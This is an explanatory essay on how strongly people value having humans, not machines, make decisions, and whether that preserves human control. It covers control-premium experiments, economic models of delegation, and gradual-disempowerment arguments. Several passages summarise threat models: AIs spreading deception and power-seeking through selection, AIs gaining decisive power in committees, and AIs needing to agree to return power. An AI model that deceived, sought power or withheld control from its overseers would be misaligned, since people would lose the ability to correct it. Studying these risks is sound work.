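# How Strongly People Value Keeping Decisions in Human Hands, and Whether That Preserves Human Control

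## What it means to keep a decision in human hands

A hypothetical bank lets loan applicants choose who judges their applications. An automated system is free and wrongly refuses one in twenty sound applicants. A human loan officer costs $40 and wrongly refuses one in ten. Some applicants will choose the officer anyway, despite the higher price and error rate. Economists and psychologists try to measure how many people choose this way and how much they would give up to do so. The answer also matters to people who worry about AI, because if enough people choose human decision-makers, humans might keep control of the institutions they live under, even once machines are better at running them. It is also possible that such choices would only delay the loss of control.

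A decision right is the authority to make a given choice, whoever bears the consequences, and delegation means handing that right to another person or to a machine. The bank holds the right to approve the loan and delegates it to the officer or the system. The applicant only has a say in which one decides. Suppose approval is worth $2,000 to her and the officer is five percentage points more likely than the system to refuse her wrongly. Choosing the officer then costs her $100 on average, and the $40 fee brings her total cost of keeping a human in the job, D, to $140. Her control premium, θ, is the most she would give up to have the officer decide, so she chooses the officer as long as θ is larger than D. D grows as the system gets cheaper or more accurate, but it is much less clear whether θ grows too.

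### Three preferences that people run together

"Keeping things in human hands" could describe people who want quite different things, such as a saver who picks her own investments, a defendant who wants a judge rather than a program to sentence him, and a shopper who pays extra for a hand-thrown mug.

The saver wants to make her own decision, and a human adviser making it for her may bother her as much as a program would. This preference can even reduce human employment, since she may never speak to a broker again if software lays out the options and leaves the final choice to her. The defendant can't decide his own case, but he cares whether a person or a machine does. The shopper has no stake in any decision beyond the purchase. She likes that a person made the mug, but she may not mind an algorithm setting her mortgage rate.

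The reasons behind these wants differ as well. In *What will remain for people to do*, the economist Daniel Susskind distinguishes an outcome from the process that produces it, and divides the reasons for valuing a human process into taste and morality. Chess is a matter of taste. Programs have beaten the best humans since the 1990s, but people still watch humans play because they enjoy seeing a person push against human limits. Similarly, a dying patient may want somebody who feels her distress, not just a system that correctly identifies it. In the moral cases, people think a human *ought* to pass sentence or fire the weapon, perhaps because only a human can answer for the result, or because being judged by a fellow human carries a kind of solidarity. Susskind concedes that the line between taste and morality blurs in practice. It still matters here because the shopper's reasons are nearly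 all taste, while the defendant's may be mostly moral, and a moral conviction could be less sensitive to price.

An experiment by two economists shows that people can value doing a task themselves without caring whether a human does it for them. In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had participants design small computer games with an AI coding agent, then shop for games designed by other participants or by an AI alone. As designers, most would pay to do the task rather than skip it. The bonus was no doubt part of the reason, but most would also pay for a personal link to the finished game. As customers, they showed no detectable extra demand for human-designed games when labels identified the designer. These were browser games that people play for a minute, so the result may not extend to mugs, and still less to criminal sentences.

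### Buying from people is not the same as steering

Even if the shopper's preference turns out to be strong and very common, it would give humans less control over the economy than one might hope.

Philip Trammell's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (Forethought, 2026) calls goods "human-intrinsic" if their value depends partly on a person having provided them. A live concert is the standard example, because employing human performers is part of what putting on a concert means. Concert-goers pay for those performers, but hardly anyone would pay extra for a human to design the amplifiers, run the power grid or decide where the next chip factory goes. Trammell points out that unless people care about human work deep in the supply chain, machines will eventually be built by other machines.

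On the Dwarkesh Podcast, the economist Alex Imas was asked about a scenario in which people keep paying one another for ballet and coffee but also buy goods from an automated economy that has no demand for human baristas. Money would then flow out of the human economy, with little reason for it to return. Human services could grow every year and still shrink as a share of the whole economy.

A human provider may not be the one making the decision. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, raises the possibility that teams of humans and AI assistants will outcompete people working alone, while the values in their work drift away from what unassisted humans would have expressed. A customer who insists on a human lawyer could get one who reads out what the model wrote. Similarly, if the loan officer approves whatever the software recommends, the applicant has paid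 $40 to deal with a person, but the bank has still delegated the decision to the software.

### The gradual disempowerment argument

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity as a whole could lose influence through many separate decisions to replace people with AI, each of which makes sense to whoever makes it. This could happen without the sudden takeover by a power-seeking system that most accounts of losing control to AI involve.

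Economies, states and cultures serve people, though often not very well, partly because people deliberately influence them by voting and by taking their business elsewhere. Kulveit and colleagues emphasise a less obvious reason: these institutions have always depended on human labour and thought. A government that starves its workers has no tax base, and an army needs soldiers who are willing to fight. Nobody had to design this safeguard, and it is easy to overlook because every society has had it.

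If machines become better and cheaper than people at the work, a firm that keeps its people pays more for less and loses business to firms that don't. Ministries, newspapers and armies face similar pressure. As these institutions stop depending on people, the safeguard which that dependence provided disappears. The deliberate controls weaken too, because the systems reinforce one another. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend the profits on changing laws and opinions so that they can replace more of them. A state that lives off taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Eventually, humans could lose influence in an absolute sense, no longer able to command resources or affect outcomes in any way that matters, and they may be unable to secure even their own subsistence. The loss could also be relative, with people living comfortably and human culture flourishing,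 but only as a marginal part of a world no longer driven by humans.

The economist Tyler Cowen has asked when humans were ever in control, and doubts that AIs would collude against them. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies that the argument about gradual disempowerment doesn't require AIs to collude or disobey anyone. Human preferences, weighted very unequally, mostly shaped the world although no group of people ever ran it, and the system needed people to do the work. Mowshowitz puts more weight on people's ability to strike or rebel than on the link between taxes and representation, but both kinds of leverage disappear once people are no longer needed.

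Tom Davidson's objection, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, seems harder to answer. He argues that people can lose their jobs without losing their money. If humans own the machines and collect the profits, they will still dominate demand, including demand for culture, however much AI supplies. (Davidson does expect economic power to concentrate heavily among a smaller group of humans.) In this scenario, ownership keeps humans in control, and a taste for human work contributes hardly anything. Kulveit replies, in *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens*, that economists treat human preferences as fairly stable and humans as the only consumers, and that advanced AI could break both assumptions. A five-year-old has preferences, but her parents can usually change them, often just by pointing out consequences. If machines far more capable than people can change our preferences in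 a similar way, dominating demand may do little to keep humans in control. This dispute is unresolved.

### Why anyone looks to consumers for help

Kulveit and colleagues discuss remedies such as rules that require human oversight and cultural norms that favour human agency, but they regard these mostly as stopgaps. Firms and countries that follow such rules or norms put themselves at a disadvantage. Zvi argues that the norms bind only humans and go against very strong incentives.

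A preference among buyers is different because it changes what is profitable. If customers will pay enough extra for a human loan officer, a bank that keeps its officers makes more money than one that fires them, so competition favours the humans without any law or agreement. As long as people are still needed to produce something that others badly want, institutions keep some of their old reason to look after the people who produce it. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas makes a hopeful case of this sort, beginning with Starbucks. Its coffee is so standardised, and machines that could replace its staff have existed for so long, that it ought to be among the first places where human labour disappears.

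But a taste for human-made products keeps humans in production only if it outweighs any advantage the AI has in quality, as Conlon and Schwardmann note. Susskind doubts that many people would choose the human process however good the alternative became, which economists call a lexicographic preference. Someone who prefers a human doctor to an equally good machine may change her mind if the machine misses half as many cancers. In the Forethought essay, Trammell guesses that human-intrinsic goods will slow the long-run fall in the labour share (the fraction of national income that pays for human work) but not reverse it. If people would give up the human process for a large enough improvement in quality, the next step is to find out how large it would have to be.

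### Measuring what people would give up

The basic quantity is willingness to pay, the highest price a person would accept for an option. Asking for it directly works badly, because a person who won't have to pay can name a generous figure for the human loan officer and feel good about it. If her answer sets the price she pays, she has a reason to name a low one.

A method named after Becker, Degroot and Marschak (1964, *Measuring utility by a single-response sequential method*) gets around this problem. The person states the maximum price she would pay, and then a random draw sets the actual price. If the draw falls below her maximum, she buys at the price drawn. Otherwise, she buys nothing. Conlon and Schwardmann used this method with a spinner that landed between $0 and $1.

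Her stated maximum affects whether she buys but not what she pays, so she does best by stating her true maximum. If the human option is worth 60 cents to her, her best answer is 60 cents.

- If she truthfully says 60 and the spinner lands on 35, she pays 35 and comes out 25 cents ahead.
- If she says 40, hoping for a bargain, and the spinner lands on 50, she misses a purchase that would have left her 10 cents ahead.
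- If she says 80, to look supportive, and the spinner lands on 70, she must pay 70 for something worth 60.

If every price from 0 to 100 cents is equally likely, a person who values the option at *v* dollars and states *s* gains *vs* − *s*²/2 dollars on average, which is largest when *s* equals *v*. For *v* = 0.60, stating the true value earns 18 cents on average, and stating either 40 or 80 cents earns 16. Being 20 cents off therefore loses only 2 cents, and being 5 cents off loses about a tenth of a cent. The method removes the motive to lie but gives people very little reason to think hard about the exact number, so individual answers are probably noisy. A price range that starts at zero also can't identify people who would pay to *avoid* the human.

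Even an honest answer mixes two things. The applicant may want the officer because she likes dealing with a person, or because she suspects that an officer will be kinder to someone with her odd employment history. Only what remains after subtracting the expected effect on outcomes is the intrinsic value of the decision right. Some experimenters deal with this by making the human and machine options perform identically. Conlon and Schwardmann instead told some customers who had designed each game and kept others in the dark. If the uninformed paid 10 cents more for the machine's games and the informed only 4 cents more, the other 6 cents would be the value of the human label itself. (Those are made-up numbers.)

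When decisions have uncertain results, researchers often use certainty equivalents. The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure amount a person finds exactly as good as the gamble. For example, a person might be indifferent between $42 and an even chance of $100 or nothing. Suppose she wants $47 to give up the gamble when it results from her own choice, but $42 when a gamble with the same odds and prizes results from somebody else's. Holding the decision right is then worth $5 to her. Her dislike of risk affects both figures, so it largely drops out of the comparison.

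Psychologists more often collect ratings, such as how much a person trusts an officer or an algorithm on a scale from 1 to 7, and report the result as Cohen's d. This is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. In Conlon and Schwardmann's first study, customers would pay 10 cents more on average for one type of game than for another, and the standard deviation of their answers was about 32 cents, so d was 0.31. If the answers followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen valuation of the favoured type would be higher than one of the other type about 59 times in 100.

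Cohen's d lets researchers compare studies that used different scales, but unlike D, it is not an amount of money. If people would pay an average of 5 cents extra for a human, with a standard deviation of 5 cents, then d is 5 divided by 5, or 1, which is a very large effect by the usual convention. Yet about 84 percent of customers would still choose a machine that did the job equally well for 10 cents less.

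## How a taste for control enters a model of delegation

The figure of 84 percent comes from a very simple model of delegation, in which a person keeps the human option as long as θ is at least as large as D. People differ in θ, so let F(D) be the fraction of people whose premium is below D. (F is the cumulative distribution function of the premiums. Strictly, it also counts anyone whose premium equals D exactly, which rarely matters.) The human share is whoever remains:

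H = 1 − F(D)

This is only an illustration. It covers one decision at one moment, and everybody in it knows her own θ and faces the same D.

Suppose five applicants at the hypothetical bank have premiums of −$30, $20, $60, $150 and $400. The first would pay $30 to avoid the loan officer. If the officer were as accurate as the system, D would be only the $40 fee. F(40) is 0.4, so three of the five would choose the officer. The officer's extra mistakes raise D to $140. F(140) is 0.6, so two still choose the officer.

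At D = $140, officers would still handle two applicants in five, even though the average premium in this group is only $120. Raising the highest premium from $400 to $4,000 would lift the average to $840 without changing H. The model therefore needs the number of people with premiums above and below D, which is harder to measure than an average.

Economists have used the same algebra since 1957, when Gary Becker modeled employers who would rather not hire black workers. In the version in Williams's MIT lecture notes, *Discrimination* (2015), an employer with a distaste *d* for group *b* acts as if each worker from that group cost *d* more than the actual wage. She hires them only if *w*ₐ − *w*ᵦ ≥ *d*, that is, if the wage saving is at least as large as her distaste. If group *a* is humans and group *b* is machines, *d* becomes θ and the wage saving becomes D. The moral difference between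 the two cases is enormous, but Becker's successors spent decades working out when such a taste survives competition, and most of their findings carry over.

### Caution, factors and amounts

Many models of delegation to AI have no term θ for a taste for control. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) makes delegation depend only on performance. A user who knows the AI's error V(x) on a task x delegates if and only if V(x) ≤ q, where q is the error at which using the AI becomes no better than going without it.

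A user who doesn't know V(x) may delegate only if even a pessimistic estimate of it falls below q. Say q is 10, her best guess of the error is 8, and her pessimistic estimate is 12. She keeps the task, and an observer might infer that she has a taste for control, since the machine would probably have helped. But enough evidence about the machine would change her mind, whereas a real taste for control, θ, would remain. In practice, her caution may be hard to distinguish from a taste for control, because she would get that evidence mainly by delegating.

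*Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (2025) also compares performance alone, but suggests a way to add a desire for control: the person adopts the machine only if its average loss is lower than hers by some factor. This rule behaves differently from θ when machines get very good. Suppose an applicant wants the system to make at most a third as many errors as the officer. The bank's system makes half as many, so she stays with the officer. She would switch to a system that made no errors, and so would anyone else with a finite factor. With a premium in dollars, a free and perfect system raises D to $240 (the $40 fee, plus a 10 percent chance of losing a $2,000 approval), and the applicant with the $400 premium still wants the officer. An experiment at a single error rate can't distinguish people who require a factor from people who require a dollar premium.

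### Whose premium pays the officer

So far θ has described the applicants' preferences, but it could also describe those of the bank's owner, who may want people to make the decisions in her firm. She can follow the same threshold rule, though she needs a source of money to pay for keeping those decisions with people.

Suppose two lenders each judge 1,000 applications a year, and officers and software are equally accurate. Each application costs $50 to process, plus $40 if an officer judges it instead of software.

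| Situation | Profit per application, lender with officers | Profit per application, lender with software |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge $100 | $10 | $50 |
| Both charge $85 | −$5 | $35 |
| Applicants pay $130 for an officer, $85 for software | $40 | $35 |

The owner of the first lender values human judgement at $60 per application, more than the $40 it costs her. At a fee of $100, she gives up $40,000 a year in profit for something worth $60,000 to her. Then her rival cuts the fee to $85. If applicants don't care who judges them, she has to match it, and she now runs at a loss of $5,000 a year. Her θ still exceeds her D, so she keeps her officers under the threshold rule, but her satisfaction brings in no money to cover the loss.

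In the bottom row, the applicants have the premium instead. If enough of them will pay an extra $45 for an officer, the lender with officers is more profitable, and its rival has a reason to start hiring them. As more lenders did so, competition would push the extra fee down towards the $40 that an officer costs, and applicants with higher premiums would keep the difference. The most a consumer would pay is therefore an upper limit on the price of human judgement, which could be much lower.

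Segregated businesses in the United States are a grim example of a market serving its customers' tastes. *Competition and Consumer Discrimination*, a study of the decades before the Civil Rights Act of 1964, includes a model in which some majority customers dislike consuming alongside minorities. In equilibrium, the ratio of non-discriminatory to discriminatory firms is proportional to the ratio of minority to majority consumers. Competitors don't drive the discriminatory firms out of business, because those firms' customers are paying for the discrimination. The encyclopedia entry *Discrimination, Taste For* also contrasts customers with employers, noting that a customer's taste can last as long as she is willing to pay for it.

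An applicant who wants to be judged by a human must also be able to pay for it. Kulveit and colleagues point out that consumers have less influence over the economy as their share of its resources falls, and most people's income comes from work. If applicants lose their jobs, the premium they can pay for a human decision shrinks, even if they want one as much as ever.

Workers can have a premium too, and theirs lowers D. A loan officer who finds the work meaningful may accept $30 where she would otherwise want $40. *Replaceable but Employed* (Gans, 2026) models what happens to this discount when a machine can do the same job. The work means less to her, so if wages adjust fully, she has to be paid more to do it. The human option becomes more expensive even though the machine hasn't improved. A developer may profit from demonstrating a machine publicly before licensing it, because the demonstration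 itself makes human work less attractive.

### Selection against owners who keep control

Becker predicted the owner's trouble in the middle row. Black (1999), in *Investigating the link between competition and discrimination*, summarises his argument that employers forgo profit to indulge a taste, and that competition drives the taste out of the market over the long run. Kenneth Arrow, whom Williams quotes, objected that the theory "predicts the absence of the phenomenon it was designed to explain".

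Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, made a similar argument about AI in evolutionary terms. Natural selection needs only variation, retention (later versions resemble earlier ones) and differential fitness (some variants spread faster than others), so it can act on web browsers and ideologies as well as on animals. Hendrycks focused mainly on the traits of AI systems, and argued that deception and power-seeking would tend to spread. But the paper also includes a story in which firms give AIs more and more decisions, drop the checks after months or years without an error, and hand over bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. In the story, companies and countries that resist are "simply" outcompeted.

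This could happen among the lenders without any owner changing her mind. The owners vary in θ, each keeps her policy from year to year, and the more profitable lender can reinvest more. If the two lenders start out the same size, and the one with software grows by 10 percent a year while the one with officers grows by 2 percent, the lender with officers falls from half of the market to 18 percent in twenty years.

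Hendrycks presented the story as hypothetical and far from certain, and acknowledged that unprecedented coordination could block the selection. A more basic problem is that selection among firms favours profit, and the premiums consumers pay are part of profit. In the bottom row of the table, the lender with officers has more to reinvest. The argument is therefore much stronger for owners who keep control for their own satisfaction than for firms whose customers pay for it. The same is true of Kulveit and colleagues' argument about firms.

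An owner without such customers needs some protection from competition, and the simplest kind is market power. If nobody can undercut her, she can keep charging $100 and pay for her officers out of profit. Becker had noticed that monopolistic enterprises discriminated against black people more often than others did, and Essential Scholars (2023) recounts how Armen Alchian and Reuben Kessel set out to explain this in 1962.

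Patient capital can also work, depending on what the owner likes. In Becker's version, she dislikes one group of workers. Goldberg (1982), in *Discrimination, Nepotism, and Long-Run Wage Differentials*, recast this distaste as a liking for the other group and found that firms with and without the taste could both survive in the long run. Hull (2015), in *Tweaking Becker (1957)*, explains why through the price at which an owner would sell. Suppose the rival offers to buy the lender with officers, which would earn $35,000 a year if software did the judging. An owner who only dislikes machines is losing $5,000 a year to avoid them, and she could avoid them just as well by selling. An owner who enjoys running a firm where people decide gets $60,000 worth of enjoyment for her $5,000 loss, and she turns the offer down because she would lose that enjoyment if she sold.

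So two owners who run their firms identically can have quite different prospects if one is averse to algorithms and the other is attached to human judgement. Hull notes that Goldberg's result holds only if the owner has no cheaper way of indulging her taste outside the firm. Refusing to sell also doesn't cover the annual loss, so she needs savings, a foundation's backing, or some advantage that keeps the firm in profit.

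Williams describes another reason an owner might keep a firm, drawn from work by Kerwin Charles and Jonathan Guryan. An owner who sells may have to take a job among the people she wanted to avoid. Similarly, someone might keep an unprofitable firm going because every job on offer would put her under a software manager. That motive would presumably grow as software managers became more common.

If the law requires every lender to employ officers, both lenders have costs of $90 and neither can undercut the other by automating. Every applicant then pays for the officers, even the one who would have paid $30 to avoid them.

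### Formal models of human control

No model from 2025 or 2026 appears to combine a taste for human control with firms that compete over it. *Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) comes closest. It defines a person's welfare as W(x, r, s), where x is the goods she consumes, r is a set of rights bearing on her autonomy, and s describes institutions such as liability rules and checks on manipulation. Two people with identical goods can differ in welfare because one has more say over her own life. This is the intrinsic value of a decision right in different notation, and θ would be the most x a person would give up to keep some part of r.

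In Perrier's model, people can trade some of these rights at a price, while others are fixed by assignment or protected by institutions. The main theorem extends a classic result about markets. If prices or institutions cover everything that matters to people's autonomy, a competitive equilibrium is efficient, meaning that no rearrangement of goods and tradable rights could make somebody better off without making somebody else worse off. An efficient outcome can still have an H of zero. If software companies offer each applicant more than her θ for the right to a human decision, every applicant sells and is satisfied with the trade. Perrier doesn't estimate how strong the taste for control is, and the theorem concerns only efficiency, so we can't infer from it how much control people end up with.

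In other recent models, people have reasons other than taste to keep control or to keep buying from one another. In *Adopting AI Technologies without Traps* (2026), two humans and an AI trade services. Buying from the AI brings the larger immediate reward, but in one equilibrium each human buys only from the other. The AI always buys from itself, so each human gets back money paid to the other human but not money paid to the AI. H is 1 in this equilibrium, although nobody has a preference for humans. This seems less likely to work among millions of people, where a customer's money is very unlikely to return to her.

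*Delegation Rights* (2026) examines who controls how an AI agent operates a user's account on a platform. In that paper, control is valuable because it strengthens a party's bargaining position. If the platform can veto the agent, the user and the agent's developer expect to lose part of the return on anything they build, so they invest too little. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reviews evolutionary models in which payoffs and errors determine who delegates. In one of them, choosing a ready-made artificial agent does best in the long run.

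In the RAND report *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) instead measure who has the power to decide, using social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions. A coalition is decisive if the group adopts whatever the coalition's members agree on, regardless of what everybody else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any member would end that power. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

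In a loan committee of five people that decides by majority, any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten such coalitions, all human. If AI systems replace two members, only one of the ten is still all human. If a third member is replaced, none is. The three AI systems can then decide anything without a human vote, and the two remaining people need at least one AI vote to decide anything. The minimal coalition size is three throughout, so the change shows only in the coalitions' composition.

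Moon and Boudreaux call this route AI enfranchisement. The other routes are human disenfranchisement, where fewer people have a role in decisions, and agenda control, where AI determines which options people get to consider. The end state is a single minimal coalition that is decisive for every choice. A human junta could also be such a coalition, so it matters who the members are. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux gives reasons why people might not recover from this end state: the AIs would have to agree to hand power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be slow and expensive.

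Neither the report's summary nor the interview mentions a taste for human decisions. If a human left the committee, the measures would give the same result whether the other members regretted it or welcomed it. Moon and Boudreaux's main remedy doesn't rely on taste either. They recommend minimum levels of human participation in areas such as democratic governance, military applications and critical infrastructure, which would work like the law that requires every lender to employ officers.

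Agenda control is also a problem for H. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies a distinction that the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole drew in 1997 between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, which belongs to whoever controls the information and takes the initiative. A system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even while managers still approve every decision. If software chose which three of thirty loan policies the committee saw, and the five human members voted on those three, H would still be 1.

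## What people pay to keep a decision from another person

A taste for control has no effect in these models unless θ is larger than zero, and every value of θ so far has been invented. Economists have measured this taste most carefully in experiments without machines, where a person either makes a decision herself or lets someone else make it. A saver who picks her own investments faces this choice whenever an adviser offers to take over.

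Suppose the adviser would earn her $300 a year more than she earns by herself, even after his fee, and she turns him down. She may be giving up the money to keep control, but she could have other reasons. She may think she is the better investor and so not believe she is giving up anything. She may dislike risk, and his portfolio may rise and fall more than hers. She may expect to regret handing over her savings if he loses them, or suspect that he recommends whichever funds pay him a commission. Her refusal reflects an intrinsic value of the decision right only if she would also turn down an honest adviser with a long record and a cautious portfolio.

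Some motives also favor delegating. *Deciding for others alters metacognition leading to responsibility aversion* (2026) points out that delegating can reduce a person's control but also relieve her of responsibility for the outcome. A saver might enjoy deciding and still hire the adviser so that she has somebody to blame.

Researchers can try to correct for these motives by asking people about their beliefs and their attitude to risk, and attribute whatever the corrections don't explain to a taste for control. Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2023), in *Intrinsic Preferences for Choice Autonomy*, object that the remainder could just as well come from errors in the corrections or from a motive that nobody measured.

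### Finding the point of indifference

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, measured the value more directly. They paired people at the University of Zurich, most of them students, as a principal and an agent with a project to carry out. The principal started with the decision right and could pass it to the agent. Whoever held it chose one of two versions of the project and then an effort level of up to 100, which was also the percentage chance of success. Only the holder paid for effort, in points.

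In the first of ten games, a successful project paid the principal 220 points in the version she preferred and 190 in the version the agent preferred. A failed project paid her 100 in either version. An effort of *e* cost 0.01*e*² points, so an effort of 60 cost 36.

The principal named the minimum effort at which she would delegate. The agent chose his effort without knowing her minimum, and he received the decision right only if his effort reached it. A yes-or-no question about delegation would have had the same problems as the saver's case, because the principal's answer would have depended on how hard she expected the agent to work.

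Suppose a principal cares only about her average earnings. If she keeps the right, she earns 100 + 1.2*e* − 0.01*e*² on average, which peaks at 136 points when *e* is 60. If she delegates, the agent will presumably pick the version he prefers, and she earns 100 + 0.9*a*, where *a* is his effort. This also comes to 136 when *a* is 40, so she should set her minimum at 40.

As with the spinner in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, she can't gain by misstating her minimum, because the number she names affects whether she delegates but not how hard the agent works. She also doesn't need to guess what the agent will do.

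Now suppose another principal demands an effort of 65 because she likes being in charge. Delegating at that effort would earn her 158.5 points. She keeps the right to decide until the agent offers her 22.5 points more than she can earn by herself, a premium of 16.5 percent.

This calculation assumes that she doesn't mind risk. If she keeps the right to decide, she ends up with either 184 or 64 points. If she delegates, she ends up with either 190 or 100. A cautious person with no interest in control might accept an effort below 40 to avoid the 64-point outcome. She might also care about what the agent earns. Bartling and colleagues therefore needed to know how much each gamble was worth to her.

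The experimenters found this out later in the session, according to the 2013 draft of the paper. Each principal saw twenty lotteries in random order, two from each game. One had the odds and payoffs she had chosen for herself, and the other had those she would have faced if the agent had just met her minimum. The experimenters didn't tell her where the lotteries came from or mention delegation in the instructions for this part. For each lottery she stated her certainty equivalent, the smallest sure payment she would take instead, and a random draw again gave her a reason to answer honestly. The lotteries also paid a second participant, as the game had paid the agent.

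By her own choice of minimum, keeping the right and delegating had been equally good in the game. So for each pair:

value of the control lottery + intrinsic value of the decision right = value of the delegation lottery

If she wants 130 points to give up the control lottery and 152 to give up the delegation lottery, then holding the right was worth 22 points to her, or 17 percent. Any dislike of risk again affects both figures, so it shouldn't create the gap. Distrust of the agent shouldn't either, because the delegation lottery already assumes that he picks the version he prefers and does the bare minimum, and he could only do better for her than that.

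### A premium of about a sixth

On average, the 69 principals valued the delegation lotteries 16.7 percent more than the control lotteries, and 83 percent of the principals placed a positive value on the decision right.

Five of the games paid exactly twice as much as the other five, and the premium was roughly twice as large too. A fixed premium of $5 would be irrelevant to large decisions, but a proportional one could affect them. If the saver expects to earn $1,500 a year from her own choices and has a premium of 16.7 percent, she turns down an adviser who would earn her $1,700 but accepts one who would earn her $1,800. However, the experiment only doubled small laboratory prizes, so the percentage may not hold for a pension.

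Bartling and colleagues also varied how much the principal's and the agent's interests in the project conflicted. The premium on the decision right was lower when they conflicted more. The researchers had expected the opposite, since some political scientists say that a person has power only if she can prevail over somebody who wants something else. People still valued the right when both versions of the project paid everyone the same and there was nothing to disagree about, which is further evidence against distrust as the explanation.

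Part of this pattern, and some of the 16.7 percent, may reflect a sense of fair effort. A principal might think the agent should work as hard as she would, and set her minimum equal to her own effort. In the first game, she would then demand 60 instead of 40, and if she didn't mind risk, she would appear to have a premium of 13 percent. The same rule would produce a premium of 39 percent in the game without conflict, and none in the two low-stakes games with the most conflict, because the best minimum there equals the best effort. The rule can't account for everything, since principals showed a premium in those two games as well. They also saw the lotteries that their choices implied and could revise those choices. But the rule predicts the effect of conflict surprisingly well.

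Loss aversion and the illusion of control, which is the belief that one can influence chance events, seem less likely to explain the premium. Bartling and colleagues measured both and found that neither was correlated with it.

The decision right in this game also combined choosing the project, setting the odds and affecting another person's earnings. When Freundt and colleagues asked people to pay just for choosing between two lotteries they liked equally, the average premium was only 5.2 percent.

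### Teams that agree and teams that don't

The original result held up well when Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter (2020) repeated the experiment in a second laboratory, in Cologne, with the original instructions. In their paper, whose main title is also *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, the 60 individual principals had an average premium of 17.0 percent.

Buffat and colleagues also had 30 pairs of people act as principals, who chatted online and had to agree on every choice. Earlier research had found that teams care more about outcomes and less about the process, so they expected a smaller premium. The premium was 17.6 percent, practically the same as for individuals.

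The premium varied widely around this average. After the experiment, each member reported whether she had felt excluded from the decisions and whether she had given up at some point. In 21 teams, both members answered no to both questions. These teams' average premium was 8.6 percent, and in four of the ten games it wasn't distinguishable from zero. In the other nine teams, at least one member had felt excluded or given up, and the average premium was 38.7 percent. Those nine teams account for about two thirds of the total premium.

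The experiment can't establish whether quarrelling makes a group cling to its authority, which would be useful to know because many decisions that people might hand over to AI belong to boards and committees. Teams were not assigned to quarrel, and members reported their dissatisfaction only at the end. People who insist on getting their way might both annoy their partners and demand a lot from the agent. Members of the nine teams were also more likely to confirm a proposal before discussing it, so some of their choices may have been careless. Still, the low figure for the harmonious teams is a reason to be cautious about applying the individual premium to organisations that work well.

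### Betting on yourself

The Zurich method takes two to three hours and a lot of arithmetic. Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) used a simpler design in *The Control Premium*. Each participant previewed logic questions from her own quiz and a partner's quiz, and estimated how likely she and her partner were to answer their own questions correctly. She then chose repeatedly between two bets. One paid $20 if she answered a question from her quiz correctly, and the other paid $20 if her partner answered one from theirs correctly. Because the prizes were the same, a participant who cared only about money would choose the bet she thought more likely to pay, regardless of her attitude to risk.

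The study accounted for overconfidence by asking participants for their own estimates. If participants had followed those estimates, they would have bet on themselves in 56.4 percent of the choices, but they did so in 64.9 percent. Owens and colleagues calculated that the average participant gave up 8 to 15 percent of expected earnings to keep control.

The 2012 draft shows where that range comes from. Suppose a participant bets on herself when she thinks her partner is 4 percentage points likelier to be right, but bets on him when he is 16 points likelier. Her limit is somewhere in between, and the halfway point is 10 points, or $2 of expected winnings. Applying this halfway rule to everyone gives an average premium of $1.19, about 15 percent of the $8 that a bet earned on average. But the rule can assign a premium even to someone who never took the worse bet. When Owens and colleagues set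 the premium of such people to zero, the average falls to $0.62, or 8 percent, and only about a quarter of participants have a positive premium. Some of the people set to zero had faced bets where they and their partner had equal chances of being right. Most of them bet on themselves every time, so they may have had a very small premium.

Nearly all participants chose the better bet when it was more than 20 percentage points more likely to pay than the other. With a $20 prize, this means hardly anyone would give up more than $4 of expected winnings.

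People seem to favor betting on themselves more when they can't see what it costs. In the draft, most participants had their own estimates on the screen as they chose, and they bet on themselves in 59.9 percent of choices, compared with the 56.3 percent predicted from those estimates. Another 22 people saw the questions instead, gave no estimates, and bet on themselves in 64.9 percent of choices. Any prediction for these 22 has to come from other participants, so the first group's gap of 3.6 points, which compares people's choices with their own beliefs, is the more cautious estimate.

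Even this gap may not reflect a taste for control, because many people avoid bets with unclear odds, and people usually know more about their own understanding of a puzzle than about a stranger's. To test this, Owens and colleagues told one group their partners' scores on an earlier quiz, how confident the partners were, and how many previous participants had solved the question. The gap between actual and predicted bets shrank from 4.4 points to 0.4, but the average premium calculated person by person rose. Owens and colleagues conclude that the control premium is distinct from a dislike of unclear odds. I consider the question open, because each group had about 30 people and the two measures moved in opposite directions.

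Pride is another possible explanation. In *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters Controlling for Control*, Benoit, Dubra and Romagnoli found that people like to bet on themselves doing well but dislike betting on themselves doing badly. If they only liked having control over the payoff, they should also like betting on failure, since anyone can deliberately get a question wrong.

The design also involves very little delegation. The participant answers her own quiz either way, and a bet on her partner gives him no authority over her. By betting on herself, she keeps something closer to self-reliance, but that may be what people value in decision rights anyway. In *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights*, Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020) ran experiments in France and Japan to separate self-reliance from a desire for power and a desire for independence from others.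 Self-reliance was the only significant motive in both countries. Like the saver, a person with this motive may resist a human official as much as a machine, so her premium would not help protect the loan officer's job.

### When the choice is between losses

Most of these choices were about winning something. A person choosing between two bad outcomes, such as unpleasant medical treatments, might prefer to let somebody else decide so that she has less to regret. *The Intrinsic Value of Control* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot, 2016) tested this with a guessing game in London.

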